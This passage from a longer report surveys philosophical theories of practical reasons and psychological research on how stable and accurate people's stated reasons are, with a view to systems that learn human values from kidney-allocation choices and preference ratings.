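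Street has also defended the man who ignores future Tuesdays. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disagrees with her, she distinguishes two versions of the case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets having arranged an agonising operation for that day. His earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. This complicates Parfit's example, because readers who find the man irrational may be reacting to that conflict rather than to an odd but stable preference.

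A constructivist would take "B has waited longer" as evidence of one of the speaker's commitments, and check that commitment against her others. Suppose she says that waiting counts because every patient deserves an equal chance, but she ignores the years some patients spent waiting at another hospital. Unless she can explain the difference, she is making a mistake by her own standards. In Street's view, two people with coherent but different values may both be right about their own reasons, even if one is cruel. Korsgaard would say that the cruel person is wrong, because he is committed to valuing other people whether or not he realises it.

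### Reasons as expressions of plans

Allan Gibbard asks what people are doing when they call something a reason. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argues that people who call an action rational are expressing their acceptance of norms that permit it. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he describes this state of mind as a kind of plan. On this view, thinking that a long wait is a reason to choose a patient is roughly planning to give long waits some weight when choosing.

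Philosophers call this view expressivism. The case for it begins with two people who agree on all the ordinary facts, including what each of them wants, but still disagree about what there is reason to do. Parfit would say they disagree about a further, normative fact. Gibbard says they have incompatible plans for the same situation, which explains the disagreement without any such fact.

However, people can talk about reasons without expressing a plan. Someone who says "if the wait is a reason, then time at another hospital should count too" has not committed to counting the wait. Gibbard interprets the sentence as ruling out the combination of a plan to count the wait and a plan to ignore the time at the other hospital. Critics ask whether this explains why the combination is inconsistent or merely assumes that it is.

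If Gibbard is right, a stated reason is evidence of a plan the speaker accepts, and a machine can record that plan without adopting it. But anyone who calls the reason mistaken is expressing a plan of their own. A person does this when she looks back and rejects the weight she used to give to dependants. Two administrators who disagree about the wait really disagree, because nobody can carry out both plans, and each will think the other is wrong. But an observer with no view of her own couldn't discover who was right by collecting more facts about the administrators.

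### Do reasons collapse into preferences?

If Williams or Schroeder is right, B's wait is a reason for the administrator only because it bears on something she wants. A critic could say that her reasons are then just her preferences, so it makes no difference whether a system learns the reasons or the preferences.

This is wrong if "preferences" means the preferences people reveal in their choices. The man who drinks the petrol chose it over a glass of water, and a system that only repeated his choices would give him petrol again. His reasons depend on what he would want without his false belief. A defender of preferences can sensibly model the belief separately and conclude that he prefers gin. But then the target is an informed preference, and the system needs evidence of what he believed, which his stated reason, "because it's gin", provides.

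Unlike a reason, a ranking also leaves out what a preference depends on. If we know only that Ronnie prefers going to the party to staying at home, we can't tell that he will lose interest if the dancing is cancelled. We could find out by asking him to rank more options, including parties without dancing, but we would know immediately if he told us he was going for the dancing.

To tell whether the dancing is a reason for Bradley, we need to know what he likes. In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Sobel doubts that there is a deep distinction between the reason and the desire behind it. We say that a spark caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen, because oxygen is normally present. People may likewise leave out their desires because those desires are too obvious to mention. If so, a stated reason is shorthand, and a learner has to supply the missing desire before applying the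 reason to anyone else.

How much remains of the objection depends on what determines a reason's weight. Schroeder gives the name "Proportionalism" to the view that weight is proportional to the strength of the desire and to how well the action promotes it, and he rejects it. Suppose that it is true, that weights can simply be added, and that lowering the chance of satisfying a desire counts against an action. Let d_i be the strength of desire i, p_i(a) the chance that action a will satisfy it, and b_i the chance that it will be satisfied anyway. The total weight of the reasons for a is then

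Σ d_i·(p_i(a) - b_i) = Σ d_i·p_i(a) - Σ d_i·b_i

The last sum is the same for every action, so the reasons rank actions exactly as a utility function based on the person's desires would. The reasons still show which desires contributed to the total, but someone who wanted only the ranking would not need them.

Sobel thinks Schroeder's own view pushes him towards Proportionalism. Schroeder measures promotion against the status quo. If a person already has a 50 per cent chance of getting what she wants, she has a reason to take an action that would raise it to 51 per cent, but that desire gives her no reason to take one that would lower it to 49 per cent. For any two actions with different chances, some status quo lies between them, and in that situation there must be more reason to take the action with the better chance. This shows that the weight of a reason sometimes increases with the chance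 of success, but not that it is always proportional to it.

So a desire theorist can still prefer to learn from people's stated reasons rather than their preferences, but mainly because stated reasons are more detailed and are better evidence of informed desires. For Parfit and Scanlon, the difference between reasons and preferences is larger, since a person whose preferences are complete and fully informed can still be wrong about her reasons.

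### What people would say if they were fully informed

An obvious response to the petrol case is to learn the reasons a person would give if she were fully informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith expects that fully informed people who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all want the same things. Richard Joyce accepts this kind of idealisation, but thinks that what people would want still depends on the desires they started with. A system would have a single set of reasons to learn if Smith is right, but there may be as many sets as there are people if Joyce is right.

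In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why information should make a desire more authoritative if desires are what give us reasons in the first place. Williams's answer was that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being factually informed. Sobel rejects that answer and says that an accurately informed desire is more fully a desire for its object as it really is, rather than as the person falsely believes it to be. This explains why a man who wants gin has no reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin, and why we usually trust people about flavours they have tasted.

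The idealised person may not have the same reasons as the real one. Smith's example, which he owes to Gary Watson, is a defeated squash player so angry that he might hit the winner with his racquet if he crossed the court to shake hands. His anger gives him a good reason to stay where he is, but a fully rational version of him wouldn't be angry, so he wouldn't have that reason. Philosophers such as Peter Railton therefore treat the idealised person as an adviser, and ask what she would want her actual self to want or do. The squash player's adviser can tell him to stay on his side of the net.

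Sobel argued in 1994 that no such adviser could have all the information she needs. To compare two lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, and a report cannot convey this fully. If she lives the lives one after the other, the first will affect how she experiences the second. For example, after living one life, she could not know what it is like to live the other without ever having heard of the alternatives. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would still have to remember them all at the end and judge them from a single point of view. Sobel doubts that such a point of view exists.

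In 1995, Connie Rosati further objected that a person would need a far better memory and imagination than anyone has, and perhaps different emotional responses, to absorb so much information. The informed version of her might be so different that she could reasonably ask why its opinion should have any authority over her.

A defender can respond by idealising less. To choose between A and B, an administrator needs correct waiting times and medical forecasts, but she doesn't need to have lived every possible life. This answers most of Sobel's objection, but some people count the wait as a reason because of the suffering that dialysis causes, and it is hard to know how bad that is without experiencing it. Rosati proposed in 1996 that an idealised self has authority only if the actual person, thinking about it in ordinary good conditions, would care about what that self wanted for her. This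 answers Rosati's objection, but different people may then accept different idealisations, and a system would have to find out which ones each person accepts.

A machine faces two more difficulties. Williams says that there is no fixed boundary between practical reasoning and inspiration or conversion, so there may be no definite answer to what someone would conclude after deliberating well. The machine also can't observe a fully informed person. It can tell an administrator that a waiting time was recorded wrongly and see whether she gives a different reason, but its predictions about more idealised versions of her would be very hard to check.

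Full information might not change a person's reasons much. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man, Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer. He knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his attitude, yet he often postpones a pain knowing that this will make it worse. If a system asked for his fully informed reason for postponing it, he would say that this puts the pain further in the future.

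### How far a value learner can stay neutral

A value learner can record what people say, ask what they meant and point out apparent contradictions without choosing among the four accounts. It can also correct factual mistakes, since all four accounts give it some grounds for doing so. It can keep a record of both what philosophers call subjective reasons, which depend on how a person understands her situation, and objective reasons, which depend on how the situation really is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who believes that a bottle of petrol contains water has a subjective reason to drink from it.

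A system that learns values from stated reasons can't stay neutral on what makes a consideration a reason once the facts are clear and the person is consistent. Suppose a hospital administrator gives no weight to suffering that begins after a patient leaves, and neither information nor argument changes her mind. If the system follows her, it treats her concerns as settling what reasons she has, as Williams and Street would. If it overrules her, it acts as though the suffering gives her a reason regardless of what she cares about, which Parfit would accept and Korsgaard might. Gibbard's account doesn't recommend either policy, so the designers would have to rely on norms they themselves accept.

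The same choice arises when people disagree. If their reasons only reflect different concerns, nobody has to be wrong, and the system has to find a fair compromise. But if their reasons are beliefs about a common truth, the system should give more weight to people who judge well, and widespread agreement may be evidence that they are right. These two procedures can lead to different decisions from the same answers. Designers might still defend deferring to informed people by arguing that people with different philosophical views could all accept this policy, but that is a moral claim about who should decide, and it needs its own defence.

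## Whether reasons change less than preferences

A system that learns what people value acts on their answers some time after they give them. One argument for learning from reasons is that a person's reasons may stay the same even when her choices change. There is good evidence that people change their choices when nothing about the case has changed, but much less evidence about how long their reasons last.

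### Four kinds of stability

Suppose a hospital administrator chooses patient B for a kidney and says that B has waited longer. Her answer is stable on repetition if she gives it again when asked about the same case a week later. It is stable under reframing if she also gives it when the same facts are worded differently or the patients are listed in a different order. It is stable after reflection if it survives further thought, new information and other people's arguments, and stable over years if she would still give it a decade later. Her choice and her reason can each pass or fail any of these tests.

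A value learner needs a person to give the same answer when a question is repeated or framed differently, because otherwise a single answer reveals little about her. It also needs the answer she would give after reflection, which may differ from her first, because acting on a reason she would drop after a minute's thought does not serve her. Stability over years matters more if the system sets a policy for decades than if it can ask her again.

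A change made for a good reason is not a defect. If the administrator learns that B joined the list only last year, she should switch to A, because she still thinks the longer wait counts. If she learns that some hospitals put patients on the list much later than others, she may stop counting the wait, and a system that held her to her earlier answer would be following a view she had given up. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, likewise see no problem when people change their minds in the light of reasons. They worry about people who make incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances without learning anything new in between. At least one of those judgments must be wrong, and there may be no way to tell which.

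A person's reasons can also change while their choices stay the same. The administrator could choose B this week because of the wait and next month because of the dependants.

### How often people change their choices

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, reports an early test of whether people give the same answer when asked repeatedly which of two patients should get a kidney. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the left and right positions and the order of the features shuffled. People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on easy pairs, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three hard pairs in the second study. In one hard pair, the first patient had waited seven years and would gain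 five years of life, while the second had waited three years, would gain ten and had two elderly dependants. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Six of the 60 pairs in each session were the same every time, and each of the six appeared twice per session. On average, participants changed their answers to these pairs between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and they did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. More than 1,200 people had passed the attention checks, but most did not complete three sessions. If those who did were unusually conscientious, people in general may change their answers more often than these figures suggest.

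These figures are based on response stability, the share of a person's answers to one repeated question that match their most frequent answer. Someone who chooses patient A five times and patient B once has a response stability of five-sixths, or an instability of about 17 per cent. The lowest possible stability is 50 per cent, but someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would average about 62 per cent, because one patient usually comes up more often by luck. An instability of 20 per cent is therefore about half the 38 per cent that coin-tossing would produce.

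Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In both studies, they did so more often when a model of their other choices gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, about 14 seconds compared with 9 on one hard pair.

People's answers to other moral questions change similarly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They asked the same people again six to eight days later. On average, 14 per cent of participants moved from one side of a seven-point scale to the other, with a range of 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas.

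The comparisons used to train language models may be even less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of them. The figure was 74 per cent when they had originally found one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had found it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

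Ratings can also change with the wording of a request. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a response to surface wording. But maximising power sounds like a more legitimate aim than overriding controls, so the person may have had a reason for at least part of the difference.

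Sometimes people may have no view to measure. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. Psychologists now call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had rated the same AI reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They distinguish this from the case of another person, who rated an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. She may have found the answer balanced the first time and evasive the second. She might value balance and dislike evasiveness for years, even though her rating fell.

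### Unstable choices with stable reasons

A person's choices can change although the weight she gives to each consideration stays the same. In the kidney case, suppose that a participant always gives a weight of 0.4 to each year of life gained, 0.2 to each year of waiting and 0.4 to each dependant. Then

s_A - s_B = 10·0.4 - 5·0.2 - 2·0.4 = 2.2

and the Bradley–Terry formula implies that she chooses A with probability 0.9. If her errors on different occasions are independent, the probability that she gives different answers on two occasions is

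2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

So she contradicts herself 18 per cent of the time without having changed her mind. Over ten occasions she would choose B about once, an instability of 10 per cent, which is well within the range that Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found. Because the same person scores 18 per cent on one measure and 10 per cent on the other, figures for changes between two occasions, such as the 14 per cent for the sacrificial dilemmas, are not directly comparable with theirs.

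If the scores differed by only 1, she would choose A 73 per cent of the time, and her answers on two occasions would differ 39 per cent of the time. Even with fixed weights, people should therefore be less stable on close calls, as both kidney studies found. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients could pick different ones on different days without changing strategy.

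A second participant might never make mistakes, but on one occasion in ten, chosen at random, the wait and the dependants might seem much more important to her, so she would pick B. Her answers on this pair would follow the same pattern as the first participant's, so we couldn't tell which of them had changed her weights and which had made errors, however many times we repeated the question.

A change in a person's weights would affect their answers throughout a session, so their answers to other pairs might help to detect it. Both kidney studies therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked whether a person's models made the same predictions. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. This small gap may understate how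 much people differ from one another compared with how much they vary between sessions, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so should have contained fewer fitting errors.

To find out how much disagreement such errors cause, Boerstler and colleagues simulated someone who always applied the same rules in the same order. The simulated person favoured whoever had waited longer, then whoever had more dependants if the waits were equal, then whoever would gain more life, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these answers agreed only 89 per cent of the time. More than half of the disagreement between models of a real person would therefore have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

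Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of nine percentage points as evidence that people change how they decide. This doesn't follow, because the simulated person also never made a mistake. The participant who chooses A nine times in ten has weights that are just as constant, but she does make mistakes, so models of her sessions would probably agree less often than models of the simulated person's.

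Keswani, Cousins and colleagues provide better evidence of real change. Their measure corrects for agreement by chance, though not for errors in fitting a model to 60 answers. They found that the models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak, at -0.12, and one sentence in the paper mistakenly calls it positive. Independent errors should be as common after a week as after two days, so they wouldn't explain a decline. But the decline doesn't show why people changed. Those with the most stable choices came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them, perhaps because they had settled on a view or were tired. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell such causes apart in individual people from choices alone, and recommend collecting data about people's reasoning.

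Instability makes people's preferences harder for a machine to learn, whatever its cause. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to those answers. A neural network based on the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 0.16 higher for the 153 people in the lower half on both measures than for the 147 in the upper half on both. Noise could explain this gap, since even a perfect model of a participant who chooses A nine times in ten would be wrong one time in ten. But predictions for the least stable group also became significantly worse over time in three of four tests, which independent noise would not explain.

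Averaging over many people may not remove the problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing these raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Part of the 13-point difference could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

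### When people give their reasons

In interviews conducted by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, people changed their reasons as well as their choices. Four of the twenty participants changed their minds about whether a feature of the patients was relevant while they were reasoning about it. Two of them did so when the interviewers asked why dependants mattered or did not matter. Another had said that a patient's weekly working hours after the transplant should not count, but then used them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. A system that had recorded these participants' first statements would have learned views that they gave up during the same interview.

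These changes may have been improvements, because thinking aloud brought up considerations that the participants cared about but had overlooked. They are evidence that people's initial reasons can change when they reflect, but not that reasons vary from day to day. The study did not include a follow-up to see whether the new opinions lasted.

Some participants also said they might choose differently if they knew more about the patients. Two thought dependants mattered only when the children, or the patient, were young. Someone who thinks this could picture toddlers on one occasion and teenagers on another, and change her choice without changing her reason. If a system asked for her reason, it could discover that it should have told her the children's ages.

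Most changes of judgment don't seem to result from reflection. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third round, again about a week later. The odds that someone would change sides between the second and third rounds were about five times higher if she had already done so between the first and second, whereas changes made for good reasons should mostly have lasted. Only 16 per cent of participants said that they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they made about a fifth of the changes. However, the questions concerned only thinking and discussion outside the study, so someone who noticed a new consideration while rereading a dilemma would have answered no.

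The closest thing to a repeated measurement of stated reasons comes from research in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who studied how moral reasoning develops. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report retest correlations for two instruments that grade the level of a person's moral reasoning. A retest correlation is 1 if the first scores predict the second perfectly, and 0 if they don't help predict them. It was 0.44 for the Moral Judgment Interview and 0.72 for a later short questionnaire, while the average for the sacrificial dilemmas was 0.66. These figures don't clearly show that reasons change less than preferences, but they come from different studies with different people. Grading the level of reasoning also misses some changes, since a person can replace one reason with another at the same level.

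### Values over years

Long-term studies have measured general values more often than reasons. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz groups values into four broad types: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports on Germans who were about 28 in 1999 and answered questions about their values every three and a half years. For openness to change, the correlation between one round and the next rose from 0.55 at the start to 0.67 at the end. For conservation, it fell from 0.69 to 0.61 over the first three intervals.

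These correlations are similar to the 0.66 for the sacrificial dilemmas, although the interval was years instead of a week. This suggests that broad values last longer than particular judgments, but the comparison favors the values because each of Schwartz's four types combines several narrower values, and averaging reduces noise. Suppose half the variance in people's answers to a single question comes from lasting differences between them and half from passing noise. Two such answers from each person would correlate at 0.5. Averaging four answers cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so two such averages would correlate at 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, even though people's views were no more stable.

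The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people about general statements concerning harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, its retest correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* cites an analysis of 492,298 people in which older people scored slightly higher on all the foundations, with an average correlation of 0.06 between age and score. This small correlation is weak evidence of stability, because the analysis compared different people at different ages. The average would hardly move if half of people came to care much more about loyalty as they aged and the other half much less.

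Someone who cares about fairness all her life could still change her reasons, since she could change her mind about whether it is fair to favour whoever has waited longest.

### Measuring reasons and choices together

These studies do not establish that reasons change less than preferences, because none of them recorded people's choices together with their stated reasons on several occasions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked participants to rate and rank the patients' features and describe their strategy only once, after the fifth session. The people with the most stable choices were not the best at reporting which features they had used. They tended to rate more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on, although the difference between the groups was only borderline significant and did not appear in their rankings or written descriptions.

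*When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* comes closer to comparing the stability of reasons and preferences. It measured students' sense of moral obligation and their moral decisions in their first and last years of college. The correlation between the two years was 0.52 for obligations and 0.53 for decisions, so the two were about equally stable. First-year obligations correlated only weakly with final-year decisions (0.14). But a sense of obligation isn't a stated reason, since a person can feel that she ought to do something without being able to explain why.

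A direct test would show people the same pairs of patients several times and ask for their main reason each time. It would have to correct for chance, because there are only two patients to choose from but many possible reasons. Suppose that a participant repeats both her choice and her main reason 80 per cent of the time, and that there are eight features she could name. If every option were equally likely, she would repeat her choice by chance half the time, and her reason one time in eight. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, her choice would score

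(0.8 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.6

and her reason would score

(0.8 - 0.125) / (1 - 0.125) ≈ 0.77

The researchers would also have to decide when two statements give the same reason. Someone might mention B's wait twice but be thinking of urgency the first time and fairness the second.

People may also repeat a reason to look consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people judged leaders who abandoned a moral position to be hypocritical and less worthy of support. A participant who remembers saying "B has waited longer" has a similar motive to say it again, and could repeat it every week even if she made it up the first time.

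## Whether stated reasons are the ones that moved people

People can make up a reason without realising it. Psychologists have studied when this happens by influencing people's choices, or secretly swapping what they chose for something else, and then asking them to explain the choice. How much this matters depends on how the reason will be used. A system that has to predict a person's next choice needs information about what moves her, while a hospital writing a policy may only need a reason she stands by.

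### Explanations that leave out the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two experiments in shops, presented as consumer surveys. In one, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The researchers asked which item was the best quality, and why. People tended to favour the item furthest to the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

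Position helps explain these choices, but presumably no shopper thought it counted in favour of a pair of stockings, so it was an explanatory reason and not a motivating one. A shopper who said her pair felt softer could have been right about her motivating reason, if the last pair she handled did seem softer to her, and her mistake would have been about why it seemed softer. Still, a system that learned from her answer would look for soft stockings and wouldn't foresee that she might pick a different pair if someone rearranged the table.

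Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would. In another of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving this out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. The students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. If the readers had been observing their own reactions, their answers should have been more accurate than these predictions.

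On this theory, people explain their choices accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and a plausible cause. Surveys about who should get a kidney come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since they list only a few features of each patient, most of them plausible reasons to choose someone. But a participant who was guessing would also give a plausible reason.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They also concede that participants may often have been right that something else influenced them more. For example, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to do tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per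 cent. Students explained that answer by saying that their mother used Tide, or that it was the best-known brand. If 10 per cent would have given the related answer anyway, about half of those who gave it didn't need the word pairs, and their explanations may have been correct.

### Defending someone else's answer

A position effect shows that some people in a group were wrong about their choices, but doesn't identify them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a test for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at once. Including participants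 who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26 per cent.

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited features that only the face they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others seemed to remember their original choice, and said they had chosen a solemn-looking woman because she smiled.

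Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people usually invent their reasons and any claim that a report is truthful needs an argument. The similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish this, just as a forged signature that nobody can tell from a real one doesn't show that most signatures are forged. It does mean that confidence and detail don't make an explanation more likely to be true, so a system that gave more weight to articulate answers would not filter out the invented ones.

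People also defend moral views they have just rejected, even though they may care more about these than about photographs of strangers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to combat crime and terrorism. A slip of paper glued to the questionnaire then came away, exposing reversed versions of some statements beside the original ratings, so someone who had opposed monitoring now appeared to support it. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

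Participants noticed 47 per cent of the reversed answers, either correcting them at the time or saying later that they had seemed wrong. But 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and three independent raters judged that 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31 per cent of reversals when that rating was at either end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice reversals than anyone else.

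If a hospital's records mistakenly say that an administrator chose A rather than B, she may well defend A when a researcher shows her the record and asks for her reason. Asking for reasons is therefore a poor way to detect errors in data about choices. These results don't favour learning from choices instead, because participants also failed to recognise that the verdicts were not their own.

An explanation may also help create a preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated this failure to notice swaps in various domains, and that people sometimes like the swapped option more within seconds of receiving it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg suspect that some of the reversed moral views might have lasted if they had not told participants about the trick, but they did not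 test this.

### When explaining a judgment changes it

The explanations so far came after the choice, but explaining first may change what people choose. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports a study of 49 students in which those who analysed why they liked or disliked different strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, taken from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, the students tasted five jams. Before rating them, half wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each one, while the rest wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams and 0.55 for those who wrote about their major.

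Wilson and Schooler found something similar when 243 students chose between university courses. Students who analysed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, and that evaluating every attribute makes the options seem more alike.

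Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study shows that thinking harms judgment. Most people lack the vocabulary to describe a jam, and most of the students had to taste all five before explaining their reactions to any of them, so they may have mixed up the jams. In an early version of the study, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but that is a small sample. Newell and Shanks also point out that students' reasons closely matched their own ratings, so the reasons may have accurately described the judgment that followed. But the students might have made a different judgment if nobody had asked for reasons, which is a problem for a value learner.

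Experts are also not an authority on which jam a student enjoys. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted this point, so they measured whether people were happy with what they chose. They asked 43 female students to rate five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including captioned photographs of cats. Half of the students first described why they liked or disliked each poster, and then all of them could take one home. Of those who had not given reasons, 95 per cent took a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had.

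The researchers telephoned the students about 25 days later and reached 40 of them. They asked, for example, whether the poster was on the wall and how much money it would take to buy it back. Students who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation averaged across the questions. Wilson and colleagues think that explaining a choice temporarily gives more weight to features that are easy to put into words, and that people later go back to their usual way of judging. This explanation would be incomplete if satisfaction also fell among people whose choice had not changed. That may have happened, because among students who took a painting, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied. But the groups are small, and some of these students may have switched from one painting to the other.

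Expertise seems to protect people from this effect. In an earlier study by Wilson and two colleagues, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, but people who knew a lot did not. Analysing reasons for choosing between kidney patients may therefore change a transplant doctor's views less than those of a member of the public who is considering the choice for the first time.

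### Keeping a verdict after losing the argument

If a person's reason supports her verdict, rebutting the reason should make her less sure of the verdict. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues tested this with a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have protected sex while on holiday together. They wrote it so that nobody would come to harm. At first, 20 per cent of participants said the siblings' behaviour was OK. An interviewer then argued against the others' reasons, but that proportion rose only to 32 per cent. Haidt calls it moral dumbfounding when people keep a moral verdict but can't find a reason that supports it. He takes it as evidence that moral judgments come mainly from intuition, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

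*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes a later summary of a further experiment in which half of the participants also had to perform a distracting task. These participants were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts did not change. This could be because the reasons had not been supporting the verdicts, or because people had good reasons but needed to concentrate to put them into words.

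Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that participants did have reasons, because they didn't believe the story. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings is bound to damage their relationship will not change her mind just because an interviewer tells her that in this case it did not. According to the lecture notes, Royzman and colleagues identified 14 people who had no supporting reasons, and only three of them disapproved. Some participants may also have taken "OK" to mean what society accepts.

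Haidt's study never went through peer review, and nobody had directly replicated it before *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017). That paper found dumbfounding in three studies, but the rate depended on how it was measured and whether the researchers used interviews or a computer. In the two parts of the third study, the rate was 20 and 16 per cent, or 32 and 24 per cent if unsupported declarations in people's open-ended answers were also counted. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives "It's just wrong" as an example of such a declaration. Counting these declarations as dumbfounding is generous, because a person's reasons have to end somewhere, and someone who says this may consider incest wrong in itself.

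Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but in that third study it affected a minority of people, even with stories designed to produce it. A commentator on *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) objects to drawing conclusions about ordinary moral decisions from the reasons people give in hard or marginal cases. The kidney case is also hard, but for a different reason. The considerations on both sides are obvious but difficult to weigh against each other.

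### Two theories of why people give reasons

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning is mainly for dealing with other people. We give reasons to justify ourselves and persuade others, and we examine other people's reasons to decide whether to believe them. This would explain why people give reasons so readily, even if those reasons are often not what moved them. It would also explain why they look mostly for reasons on their own side and often settle for the first one that sounds good enough. The theory fits the survey in the park, where people argued for the side the questionnaire indicated was theirs. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg suggest that their participants had unwittingly used their powers of persuasion on themselves.

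If Mercier and Sperber are right, a stated reason is evidence of what the speaker expects her listener to accept. An administrator explaining why she gave a patient priority might mention the patient's long wait to a hospital committee and the patient's dependants to a journalist. But giving a reason in public also commits her to it, since other people can object if she ignores waiting time in the next case. That gives her a motive to make choices she can justify, so the reason may affect her later decisions even if it had no effect on this one.

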